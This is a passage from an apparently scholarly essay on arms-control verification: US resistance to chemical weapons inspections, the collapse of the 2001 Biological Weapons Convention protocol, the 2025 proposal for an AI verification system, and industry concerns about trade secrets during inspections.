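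Nothing suggests that the Army had done so, and Smithson herself thought the United States had nothing to hide. But an inspector who meets a refusal can't easily tell whether the host is embarrassed or dishonest. One of Smithson's interviewees joked that the American escorts had to call Washington for "permission to put a different topping on the pizza". Inspectors graded each host's cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and the United States consistently got "good", the lowest of the three.

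Smithson's sources seem to have sympathized with the inspectors, and the officials involved might have told some of these stories differently. The officials had learned to escort inspectors under bilateral treaties with Moscow, where a good escort gave nothing away. A foreign diplomat told Smithson that this background was the problem.

### Companies and officials at the chemical plants

Once routine inspections of American industry began in 2000, the argument shifted to how much of a plant site inspectors could enter. If an ink factory that used listed chemicals shared a fenced site with a resin plant that used none, the OPCW might want to inspect the resin plant too, and American officials would want a specific reason first.

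According to Tucker, the companies were generally willing to compromise, but government officials, notably at the Commerce Department, "dug in their heels". The OPCW retaliated by inspecting the same firms several times, so companies suffered from their government's dispute with the organization over access that many of them would apparently have granted. Tucker does not explain the difference in attitude. Presumably plant managers wanted the inspections to end quickly, while officials had to consider how a concession at one plant would affect later inspections at others.

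Smithson reports that the chemical industry had not asked Congress for the exemptions. Before Congress set the threshold at 80 percent, industry representatives and American officials had informally agreed with other governments that mixtures with less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical should count as low concentrations.

A similar contrast came up in May 2002, when 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a hypothetical challenge inspection. Tucker (2002) summarizes their discussion in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Inspectors had received some of their best briefings at chemical companies and some of their worst at American military sites during practice challenge inspections, where the hosts tended to make the briefing "as uninformative as possible". The comparison is not quite fair, because the companies were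 hosting routine visits, while the bases were practicing for inspections prompted by an accusation and had more secrets to protect.

Disputes at the plants seem to have died down. By February 2004 the OPCW had carried out 524 industry inspections worldwide, "apparently without any significant hitches", according to the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). The article strongly criticizes American policy in other respects, so it would probably have mentioned a continuing dispute with the Commerce Department.

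### Which countries copied the exemptions

In April 2001, Tucker wrote that India and Russia were starting to copy the three American exemptions. India had already passed its *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, dated August 26, 2000, which has its own version of two of them.

Indian law matches American law most closely on samples. Section 19(7) provides that no sample taken by an inspector shall be "sent for analysis in any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". The American ban has the same effect and conflicts with the Convention in the same way.

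Section 4 lets the Indian government refuse an inspection it considers "against the interest of national security or economic interests" of the country. The American clause mentions only national security, but it lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility, while section 4 covers only a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility". If the ink factory were in Gujarat, the Indian government would have no obvious power under section 4 to turn away a routine visit. It might claim one in a challenge inspection, where the accusation could be that the factory was producing chemical weapons. But another section of the act lets inspectors carry out a challenge inspection of "any Facility or location", and it is unclear from the act how the two sections fit together.

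India did not copy the third exemption in its original act of 2000, which required everyone who made or used a listed chemical to register, whatever the quantity or concentration. Parliament did not allow for thresholds and exemptions until 2012.

Copying from the American law is by far the most likely explanation for section 19(7), and a likely one for section 4. The two clauses appeared together less than two years after Congress had passed the same pair, although any government might think of protecting its national security without an American example. The act's official statement of purpose doesn't mention the sample ban, the refusal power or the United States. Smithson writes that two countries, which she does not name, had told Bustani that they would duplicate the sample ban. She cites a newspaper report of May 1998, when the Senate had already made the ban a condition of ratification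 but Congress had not yet enacted it. India may have been one of the two countries.

The evidence on other countries is thinner.

| Country | What it reportedly copied | Evidence | How strong the case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Ban on sending samples abroad | Its own statute | Very likely copied |
| India | Power to refuse inspections | Its own statute, with different wording | Likely copied |
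| India | Refusal to let inspectors use weighing equipment | Smithson, who allows that India may not have got the idea from American conduct | Possible |
| Russia and South Korea | Limits on tagging and sampling munitions | Smithson, who says they repeated the American arguments almost word for word | Likely, but from anonymous interviews |
| Russia | The exemptions in the 1998 act | Statements by Tucker and the Arms Control Association, neither of which cites a Russian law | Asserted only |
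| China and some American allies | The exemptions in the 1998 act | The Arms Control Association, which reports threats to copy them | Asserted only |

The Arms Control Association's article lists India among the countries that had "threatened to duplicate" the exemptions, although India had passed its act more than three years earlier. Observers of the treaty were evidently not following other countries' legislation very closely, so what they wrote about Russia may also be unreliable.

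Other governments also weakened the inspections without any American example to follow. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule that lets the host photocopy inspectors' notebooks before the inspectors leave. The members adopted it in May 1997, less than three weeks after the Convention came into force and well before Congress passed the exemptions. Inspectors who know that their hosts will read their notes may hesitate to write down a suspicion, especially since any country can bar an inspector without giving a reason. Smithson and the OPCW's own legal adviser both considered the rule a breach of the treaty. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a country must exhaust every form of consultation before it may request a challenge inspection. The text of the Convention doesn't support this requirement, which would give a violator plenty of time to remove evidence.

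The American example mostly influenced countries that were already looking for ways to limit inspections. Its effect is best documented for restrictions on samples, which the United States was the first to impose.

### Why no country has requested a challenge inspection

Between April 1997 and October 2017 the OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections. It has never carried out a challenge inspection, and there is no public record of a request for one up to 2026. The main test of the power in section 307 has therefore never taken place. All three exemptions are still law.

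The Arms Control Association's article puts much of the blame on the exemptions for Washington's failure to challenge Iran, China or Russia, whose declarations American officials doubted. It acknowledges that Washington might have had many reasons, but calls the exemptions "the underlying context", since an accused country could claim them too.

Experts at the 2002 workshop gave more weight to other reasons for the absence of challenge inspections. A government that requests one has to give its reasons to the Executive Council, whose members will pass them on to their capitals, where they are likely to leak. Inspectors also need fairly precise information about which buildings to examine, and this may reveal a spy or an intercepted telephone line. The accused country might demand an inspection in return. Many governments would consider a request without prior private talks "a slap in the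 face", but such talks would warn the suspected country. Each year without a challenge inspection also made the first one a bigger event. Participants thought one or two a year would be healthy, so that nobody would treat them as a crisis, but they couldn't say who should go first.

The Bush administration supported challenge inspections in principle. In January 2002 John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that they were "a flexible and indispensable tool". The United States had by then repeatedly accused Iran, but it still did not request an inspection.

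Fear of retaliation is a slightly odd explanation in the American case, because section 307 should have removed that fear. If Iran had responded by demanding to inspect an American weapons laboratory, the President could have refused. Perhaps officials thought that refusing right after accusing Iran would be too humiliating, in which case the power was less useful than its drafters hoped. Or perhaps they worried more about their intelligence sources, which section 307 does not protect.

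Syria is a better test because there was so much public evidence. It joined the Convention in 2013. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2020 article by Greengarden, a law student, reports that researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the country's civil war and attribute about 98 percent of them to the government. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, firing 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research center near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the information they used to target the sites was enough to complete a request for a challenge inspection.

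The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice in 2017, under a special decision of its Executive Council, and had found no listed chemicals. Syria had delayed the first visit, and inspectors did not see the whole site. A challenge inspection that also found nothing would have let the Syrian government claim innocence. Greengarden discusses that danger, along with retaliation, the exposure of intelligence and the chance that Syria would keep the inspectors out. He does not mention section 307. He was arguing for an inspection and had every reason to address any obstacle his readers might think of. The omission therefore weakly suggests that the American power was by then not a prominent part of the problem.

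Section 307 can hardly explain why no member of the Convention has requested a challenge inspection in 29 years. The members include several pairs of hostile neighbors, and any of them could have requested an inspection of a country whose laws contain no power of refusal like Section 307. Cuba accused the United States of a violation at the Guantanamo Bay naval base but did not request an inspection, and Section 307 might have discouraged it. The provision probably made requesting an inspection, which was rarely attractive anyway, slightly less attractive, mainly to the United States itself.

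If a challenge inspection took place on American soil, the ban on exporting samples might matter more than routine visits suggest. Inspectors carry an instrument that identifies chemicals, but its software hides some of the results to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, it shows only whether a sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. It does not report unlisted chemicals. According to the workshop report, inspectors who suspected a new type of nerve agent would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory, and in the United States that laboratory would have to be American. Some Clinton administration officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory developed by the Pentagon. Smithson thought this would not work, because the OPCW had not accredited the laboratory and other members were unlikely to approve it.

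By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections, some with the OPCW taking part. A British official concluded from exercises at his own government's sites that "no building is so sensitive" that the host cannot offer some form of access. If he was right, the best argument for section 307, that some sites are too secret for managed access, is much weaker. Britain may have fewer such sites than the United States, but it also has nuclear weapons to protect. A 2019 American military news report on a test of the treaty at Joint Base Charleston, which Greengarden cites, described the rule as "anytime, anywhere inspections with no right of refusal". That was the American position in the 1980s, but it had not been American law since 1998.

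### Twenty-six years at the destruction plants

OPCW inspectors were on American military sites for most of three decades, while diplomats argued about other inspections that never took place. The Convention requires inspectors to watch a destruction plant while it operates. By early 2004 the United States had destroyed 26 percent of its stockpile. It had closed one plant, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, and was running others in Utah, Maryland and Alabama, with three more almost ready. Given that program and the world's largest chemical industry, the United States almost certainly accounts for hundreds of the OPCW's routine inspections.

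The Convention set a final deadline of April 29, 2012, for destroying chemical weapons, and the United States missed it. In *Train Wreck*, Koplow (2012) expected destruction to finish at least 11 years late. He called the delay a material breach of the treaty but did not think it involved bad faith or deception. Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American munitions on July 7, 2023, a little more than 11 years after the deadline.

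This was a serious violation, but it was not resistance to inspection, and it led to more inspection. The work took so long that international inspectors spent 11 more years at American depots than the treaty had planned for. Koplow credits the government with handling the delay partly through greater openness. The inspectors saw the program through to its end despite the quarrels over tags and scales in the first two years.

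Now that the declared stockpile is gone, routine inspections in the United States fall mainly on private companies and on the few laboratories that handle Schedule 1 chemicals for research or defense. Escorts no longer guard the Army containers whose contents they once argued about, and a visit today is much more likely to resemble the one to the ink factory.

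## 1995 to 2026: The rejected inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention

No treaty sends inspectors to vaccine factories to look for germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors, no compulsory declarations and no equivalent of the OPCW. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty, that would have added all three. The United States rejected it in July 2001, four months before the negotiators hoped to finish.

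### A ban without inspectors

After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his administration was willing to ban them without inspections. It thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and Moscow would probably have refused inspectors anyway. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

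The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly kept a huge germ weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1994 the treaty's members held a Special Conference to discuss how to check compliance. A working paper of the conference recorded general support for a legally binding instrument and named declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important elements. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to every member. President Clinton backed the effort in his 1998 State of the Union address, calling for a new international inspection system to detect and deter cheating.

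By early 2001 the group's draft was 343 pages long and full of square brackets around disputed words. On March 30 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a 218-page text of his own with a compromise on each open question.

### What the chairman's text would have added

Tóth's text would have created an organization like the OPCW but with weaker powers. The table compares the text's main rules with those for a chemical plant like the ink factory.

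| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chairman's text of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to declare | Those handling listed chemicals above set amounts | Biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories, and certain sites that work with listed germs or make vaccines |
| Routine visits | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site | About two weeks' notice, about two days on site |
| Inspection on suspicion | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it | A facility investigation goes ahead only if a majority of the council approves |
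| Host's protections | Managed access | On a routine visit, the host decides what visitors see; managed access in an investigation |

The organization would have picked declared sites at random for what the text called transparency visits. Visitors would have checked whether a declaration was accurate, without alleging a violation. The negotiators' earlier draft, among the papers of the BWC Ad Hoc Group, already had separate rules for two kinds of investigation into suspected violations. In a field investigation, a team would go to the scene of a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack, while in a facility investigation it would go to a particular building, much as in a challenge inspection.

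### Whether visits could catch a violator

Ambassador Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, announced Washington's decision to reject the protocol in Geneva on July 25, 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons.

Mahley blamed the protocol's problems on its model, the treaty banning chemical weapons. Only a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognizable equipment because those ingredients are toxic and corrosive. A treaty can list all of these plants, so any plant missing from the list looks suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could be used for weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States in the thousands,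 if not the tens of thousands, and said they changed too often for any list to stay accurate.

Inspectors also can't account for bacteria by quantity, as they do for chemicals. At a chemical plant, they can ask where two tonnes of solvent went. But bacteria multiply, so a small vial can seed a large fermenter, and a plant can kill a batch with steam and grow another later. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, so finding it doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. The same fermenter could be making vaccine one month and a weapon the next.

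In testimony submitted to Congress that June, Owen James Sheaks, the assistant secretary of state for verification, described how a violator could evade the protocol, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The violator would leave the weapons site undeclared or hide the weapons work behind real research. Approving an investigation and getting inspectors to the site would probably take long enough for the violator to clean up. The violator could claim an innocent use for any equipment that remained and, as a last resort, cite managed access to refuse entry.

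Mahley described the odds as "twice-removed randomness" because an almost random set of sites would be declared, and visitors would see a random sample of those. If a country declared 50 sites, including one where it was violating the convention, and visitors went to two of them each year, the guilty site would have a 4 percent chance of being visited. If such a visit had a one-in-ten chance of turning up something odd, the violator's risk would be 0.4 percent a year. There would be no risk if the guilty site was never declared.

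The protocol's defenders replied that random visits were meant to keep sites' declarations accurate, not to catch violators, whom investigations would deal with. These defenders included Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led the Federation of American Scientists' work on biological weapons, and Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defense establishment, who had followed the talks clause by clause with colleagues at the University of Bradford. They pointed out that the declared sites were not a random set, because the text singled out the kinds of work most relevant to weapons.

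The Ad Hoc Group's mandate was to strengthen confidence in compliance, a more modest aim than proving compliance. Sheaks acknowledged that the Clinton administration had sought transparency, but he declined to discuss how much transparency the text offered or what it might be worth, and so he did not answer the main argument for the protocol.

His objection to investigations is harder to dismiss, because a team that arrives days after an accusation may find that the laboratory has already been cleaned. But records are harder to get rid of than traces in equipment. In the mid-1990s, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had powers that no government would accept voluntarily, so their success is weak evidence of what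 Tóth's investigators could have done. But Mahley had claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful information, and the inspections in Iraq are a clear counterexample.

He also complained that most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were also the least likely to be making weapons. This is a fair description of how the protocol would have affected the United States, which would have hosted many visits and probably learned little from visits to friendly countries.

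### Biodefense, company secrets and export controls

The United States had the largest biodefense program that any participant in the talks had described. Two weeks before the Geneva speech, Mahley warned Congress that sharing details with an international organization could give terrorists "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities" (*U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). A list of the germs a country has no vaccine for would indeed be useful to an attacker.

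Mahley argued in Geneva that a violator could hide a weapons program in any biodefense work that the declaration rules left out, but that rules covering all such work would put American secrets at unacceptable risk. The reply was that a declaration can identify a laboratory and its general purpose without listing any vulnerabilities, and that a visitor would see only what the host chose to show. Mahley conceded that the protocol's text included a number of protections that Washington had demanded.

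Mahley argued that even harmless-looking details could be valuable confidential business information in biotechnology. A plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and its pipe layout may be why the company can produce more cheaply than its rivals. Drug companies had lobbied over the same concern. Mahley said a company would have to cover up so much that competitors or hostile governments could claim it was hiding weapons work, and it could clear its name only by revealing its secrets.

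The defenders answered that the text gave a host more control over a random visit than the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and American chemical plants had been receiving inspectors under that treaty since 2000. The administration was also criticizing managed access on two opposing grounds. Sheaks said a guilty country could use it to hide evidence, while Mahley said companies could not rely on it to protect their recipes. Both could be true, because a brief look inside a plant may be more useful to a competitor who knows the business than to an inspector looking for anthrax. But together, these objections would rule out almost any inspection, including the chemical inspections that Mahley said had worked well.

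The argument about export controls concerned the changes other countries wanted more than the text itself. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their limits on exports of chemical and biological materials. Some developing countries saw it as a cartel and wanted it dissolved once the protocol came into force. Mahley called such efforts "flatly unacceptable". He quoted one delegation's demand that week to dissolve parallel export controls, and another demand to delete the references to confidential business information. Countries would hardly have demanded those changes if Tóth had already made them. The United States could have refused further concessions on export controls and still accepted the text.

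Mahley also said that parts of the text violated requirements that had to be met for the Senate to approve ratification. He conceded that other countries could in theory abuse the conditions the United States had asked for, but said that the United States would not abuse them and that abuse by others would be obvious. He did not say which conditions he meant, so it is hard to judge whether they resembled the exemptions that Congress had written for chemical inspections.

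### A rejection of the whole approach

Mahley said that Washington could not support the text "even with changes" and that further drafting would not help. A State Department official told reporters the same day that a review had found 37 problems in the text. If Mahley was right about biology, the protocol would have been useless even if negotiators had fixed all 37.

Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that instead of inspections he suggested a stronger Australia Group, codes of ethics for scientists and better responses to outbreaks. None of these measures would have brought foreign officials into American laboratories.

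Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States and spent the rest of the session on a report about their own work. They could not agree on the report because they were divided over whether it should blame Washington. The United States was probably less isolated than an official in Geneva suggested by calling it the only country that did not support the protocol. In the spring, China and Iran had been unwilling to endorse Tóth's text as the basis for negotiation, and some of the demands Mahley complained about would have taken months to resolve. Because of the American refusal, other reluctant governments did not have to show whether they would have signed.

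### What had changed since Clinton

Mahley, who had also led the delegation under Clinton, told the conference that the United States had been voicing these doubts since 1995. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy at Clinton's National Security Council, replied in The Christian Science Monitor that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

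The negotiating record supports some of what each of them said. Clinton's negotiators had resisted compulsory routine visits for years, and accepted random ones only after the rules had become much less strict. They wanted facility investigations to require the council's prior approval, and they tried to limit what a country had to declare about biodefense. Rosenberg and others complained that American demands had weakened the protocol and that the new administration had then rejected it as too weak. Some of the delays and loopholes that Sheaks cited came from protections his own government had wanted.

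Resistance to inspectors therefore predated the Bush administration. But Clinton's officials had tried to negotiate solutions to the problems and reach a treaty, while the Bush administration decided in 2001 that the same problems proved no such treaty could work. Harris had an interest in defending her own record, and nobody can know whether two-thirds of the Senate would have approved the treaty.

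### The secret projects

On September 4, 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times described three secret American projects.

In the first, Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In the second, Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same and whether anyone would notice. The factory produced harmless bacteria. In the third, Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

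Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. The treaty permits members to keep germs for protective purposes, so Jefferson was fairly easy to defend. The bomblet was harder to defend, because the treaty's ban on weapons designed to deliver germs contains no exception for research. The CIA's lawyers could argue that a model without a fuse or germs was not a weapon, but another government that learned of such a model in Iran would probably not be convinced.

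The newspaper reported that officials said the need to keep this work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. That fits Mahley's insistence on biodefense, and it means that the legitimate national security information he referred to included projects whose legality other members might dispute. Under the protocol, the government would have had to decide whether to declare those projects.

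Secrecy was probably not the only motive, since the technical objections were serious and went back to 1995. Bacchus supported them, because a small team had bought the parts for a germ factory and assembled it apparently without attracting attention, as Mahley said a violator could. Then, in September and October, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually traced the spores to a flask at an Army biodefense laboratory in Maryland. A two-day visit would hardly have stopped the attack, but the case weakens the assumption that American laboratories were the wrong place to inspect.

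### From the December 2001 conference to 2022

The treaty's members still hoped for some agreement at their five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 19, 2001. Under Secretary of State John Bolton told them that the United States considered the protocol dead, and accused Iraq, North Korea and several other countries of pursuing biological weapons. On December 7, the last day, when delegates were close to agreeing on a final document, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group. European allies were furious at the lack of warning. To avoid outright failure, the conference suspended its work for a year. When delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance.

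In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, told the convention's members that the Obama administration would not try to revive the protocol either. This Democratic administration did not share Bolton's hostility to international bodies, but it had looked at the same evidence and accepted the technical case against the protocol, or at least found that case convenient to keep.

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022. Littlewood and Lentzos, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), list Russia's accusations earlier that year about biological work by the United States and Ukraine among the causes. The treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to find ways of strengthening the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures" (quoted in BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The United States joined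 the consensus, and in its official statement it called the outcome a step forward and named compliance and verification among the group's subjects (reproduced in EIN Presswire, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*).

### President Trump's AI verification system

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw Trump's announcement as a real change of tone after decades of tepid American statements.

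Almost no detail followed. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article in The Trench by a longtime observer of the treaty. The speech had described a single system, but in October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to apply "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" to enforcement, verification and implementation.

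On December 15, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The first question on the event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in the voluntary reports they exchange each year, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention verification until the last paragraph of his speech, and he did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to the Working Group's session that month.

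When the group met again eight months later, in August 2026, the only working paper available at the start came from Iran, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its daily reports on the session mention no American plan for an AI system. The White House had few people to write one. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, relaying reporting by The Washington Post, says that a biosecurity team of about 30 under President Biden had shrunk to a handful, some of them part-time or on loan.

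### Whether the proposal includes American sites

None of the official statements mentions inspecting a laboratory in the United States or anywhere else. The uses that DiNanno listed all involve analyzing information, which software can do from another country. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a possible system that would scan governments' annual reports, scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing records, and flag anything odd, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the government concerned would have a chance to explain.

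A system working from public data would help with one of Mahley's problems, because software can track tens of thousands of changing sites far better than a paper list. It would not help with his others, since a fermenter would still have both peaceful and military uses, and a laboratory could still be cleaned to remove evidence. It might also draw more attention to the United States than to its rivals. Of the 113 members that submitted annual reports in the latest count, 74 kept them restricted, so the system would have the most data on the countries that publish most. An American laboratory could be flagged simply because so much is known about it, and without a right to visit, nobody could resolve the question by inspecting the site.

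An AI system could still lead to inspections if the members agreed that one of its flags justified a visit, but the American position in the Working Group gives little reason to expect such agreement. The group's draft report would set up another body to discuss compliance and verification. During the August session, the United States questioned the references to legally binding measures in that part of the draft, and whether any future arrangement could be binding remained one of the difficult points.

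The United States was not the main obstacle by this time. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the draft's general direction, and Russia had reduced the members' annual meeting in December 2025 to one day of procedure. By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned them that the whole process risked "imploding" without a deal.

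The group scheduled its last session for December 7 to 11, 2026, with a review conference to follow in 2027. Even complete agreement on the draft would only begin a new round of talks about verification. The 2001 protocol had specified how many days' notice an American laboratory would get before a visit, and no government has proposed a comparable text since.

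## What companies feared inspectors would learn, and what inspections revealed

Drug and biotechnology companies had opposed part of the biological weapons protocol for years before Washington rejected all of it. By contrast, the main trade association for American chemical makers, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), joined its foreign counterparts in June 1991 in asking the chemical weapons negotiators in Geneva to open more chemical plants to inspection. Both industries said they wanted the weapons banned, but both also expected that foreign inspectors might try to learn their secrets.

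### How chemical makers came to support inspections

Tucker traced the chemical industry's change of mind in a 1993 study for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress. Part of the industry had made poison gas in the First World War, and it lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. During the Vietnam War, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their image. In 1978 the CMA began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose, and they would rather help write a treaty than have one imposed on them.

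Senior executives from ten large companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the negotiations. After a conference in Canberra in 1989, an international industry group met in Geneva and helped draft the rules for inspecting commercial plants. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who chaired the CMA's working group, said the companies had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality".

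The planned inspections focused on plants that produced dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. In 1991, the companies proposed making every plant capable of producing chemical weapons or their ingredients subject to random inspection. This would serve their interests, since any one plant would rarely see an inspector and the burden would fall more evenly across countries, but it would also make it harder for a government to hide a weapons program in an ordinary factory. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their secrets.

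The CMA mostly represented large companies. Its 180 members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity, but OTA thought the greatest danger was to small firms that depended on a single specialized process. Such a firm might not survive the theft of that process, while a company with dozens of products could.

### What drug companies would accept

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large drug companies, published its principles for the biological protocol in May 1996, early in the negotiations. By 2000 it accepted annual declarations of relevant plants and investigations of suspected violations, but it opposed routine visits.

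*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) reported that industry did not believe the value of routine visits outweighed the risk to secrets and "facility reputations". Members of a PhRMA committee wrote the article with members of the Federation of American Scientists' working group, which considered routine visits essential. *The BWC and Industry*, an article from the Indian defense institute IDSA, reported that drug associations in other countries shared both worries. They feared that a visit might expose commercial information and that a false accusation of making biological weapons might ruin a reputable company. European, American and Japanese industry groups issued a joint position in July 2001, the month the United States rejected the protocol.

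The two sides of the joint article agreed on managed access. They wanted American law to give a private plant's managers the final say over what inspectors could see. At chemical plants, government escorts had that authority. Companies, which evidently distrusted the federal government as well as the inspectors, also wanted to approve any declaration about their plants, comment on proposed inspectors and have everyone on a visit sign a confidentiality agreement.

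### What a photograph, a sample or a record can give away

Textbooks describe how to make most common chemicals, so a company's advantage often lies in small improvements found by trial and error. It might not patent them, because a patent application has to explain the invention and some improvements don't qualify. The table, based partly on OTA's list of confidential business information, gives examples of what a company might lose.

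| Secret | How a visitor might learn it | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Process conditions | A photograph of a control screen showing temperature and pressure | Copy a difficult step without years of experiments |
| Equipment layout | A walk through the plant | Work out the order of the steps |
| Yield | Purchase and production records | Calculate the company's costs |
| Catalyst | A sample from inside the reactor | Identify and buy the same catalyst |
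| Production strain | Living cells in a sample from a fermenter | Grow the organism |
| Customers and suppliers | Invoices and delivery notes | Offer the same customers a lower price |
| Expansion plans | A forecast of next year's production | Prepare for the new competition |

Yield data show why inspectors' legitimate work is hard to separate from espionage. Suppose a plant buys enough raw material to make at most 100 tonnes of a product and makes 92. Inspectors need these figures for their mass balance. A rival that makes only 85 tonnes from the same amount of raw material would learn from them that it uses about 8 percent more raw material per tonne of product, and that a more efficient process exists. A study that the CMA commissioned in 1992 found that a trained engineer could reconstruct a company's technology by combining pieces of data, none of them secret alone.

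Biotechnology companies also risked the theft of living production strains, which copy themselves, whereas a chemist who analyzes a stolen chemical sample still has to learn how to make the substance. In a 1999 law on the biological weapons talks, Congress said that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions. The research behind a product was also more expensive. OTA put the average cost of developing a new drug at about $194 million, compared with $25 million for a pesticide.

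### How much inspectors added to the risk

Companies were losing secrets long before inspectors arrived. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia chemical maker, spent more than five years investigating the theft of a latex paint formula and traced it to an Australian competitor. A common way to spy on a chemical plant was to fly over it during construction.

In 1992 an association of corporate security professionals sent a questionnaire to 5,000 American companies in many industries, and 246 replied. Of the 11 chemical companies that replied, eight reported a total of 21 attempts to steal proprietary information. Six of these attempts cost a total of $86.25 million. Current or former employees took part in 37 percent of the chemical industry's incidents, and foreign firms or governments in 35 percent. The sample is tiny, and victims of theft were probably more likely to answer, but the survey suggests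 that a competitor had easier ways to steal a trade secret than placing an agent in an international inspectorate and waiting for it to choose the right plant. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might increase the threat only marginally and that companies could manage it by preparing well.

Practice inspections supported this view. Governments held more than 40 at military and civilian sites while negotiating the chemical treaty, and American chemical companies hosted some. The companies' trials helped persuade the industry and American officials that the proposed methods were effective and tolerable, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban*, a 2004 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Hosts of British exercises at government sites learned that records they already kept under domestic law could answer many of the inspectors' questions.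 They also learned not to be too helpful, because inspectors then suspected they were being steered, a British official told Tucker's 2002 workshop.

These trials could show whether a host was able to cover a machine and still satisfy the inspectors. They provide little evidence of what a dishonest inspector would do, because the people playing the inspectors had no one paying them for stolen information.

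Inspections were tested even less at American drug plants. The 1999 law required the government to hold trial inspections at companies, universities and its own sites, but CSIS reported in 2004 that the Clinton and Bush administrations had both ignored this requirement. CSIS therefore brought together 14 experts, nearly all from the drug and biotechnology industries, to plan trial inspections.

Their trial would have lasted five days. Inspectors would tour the plant, examine its collection of strains, read its records, interview staff and cross-check important answers. The company could black out confidential details that had nothing to do with biological weapons. At a factory, inspectors would automatically sample only the final product, which a competitor could presumably buy once it was on sale. The experts believed skilled inspectors could tell a genuine factory from a disguised one.

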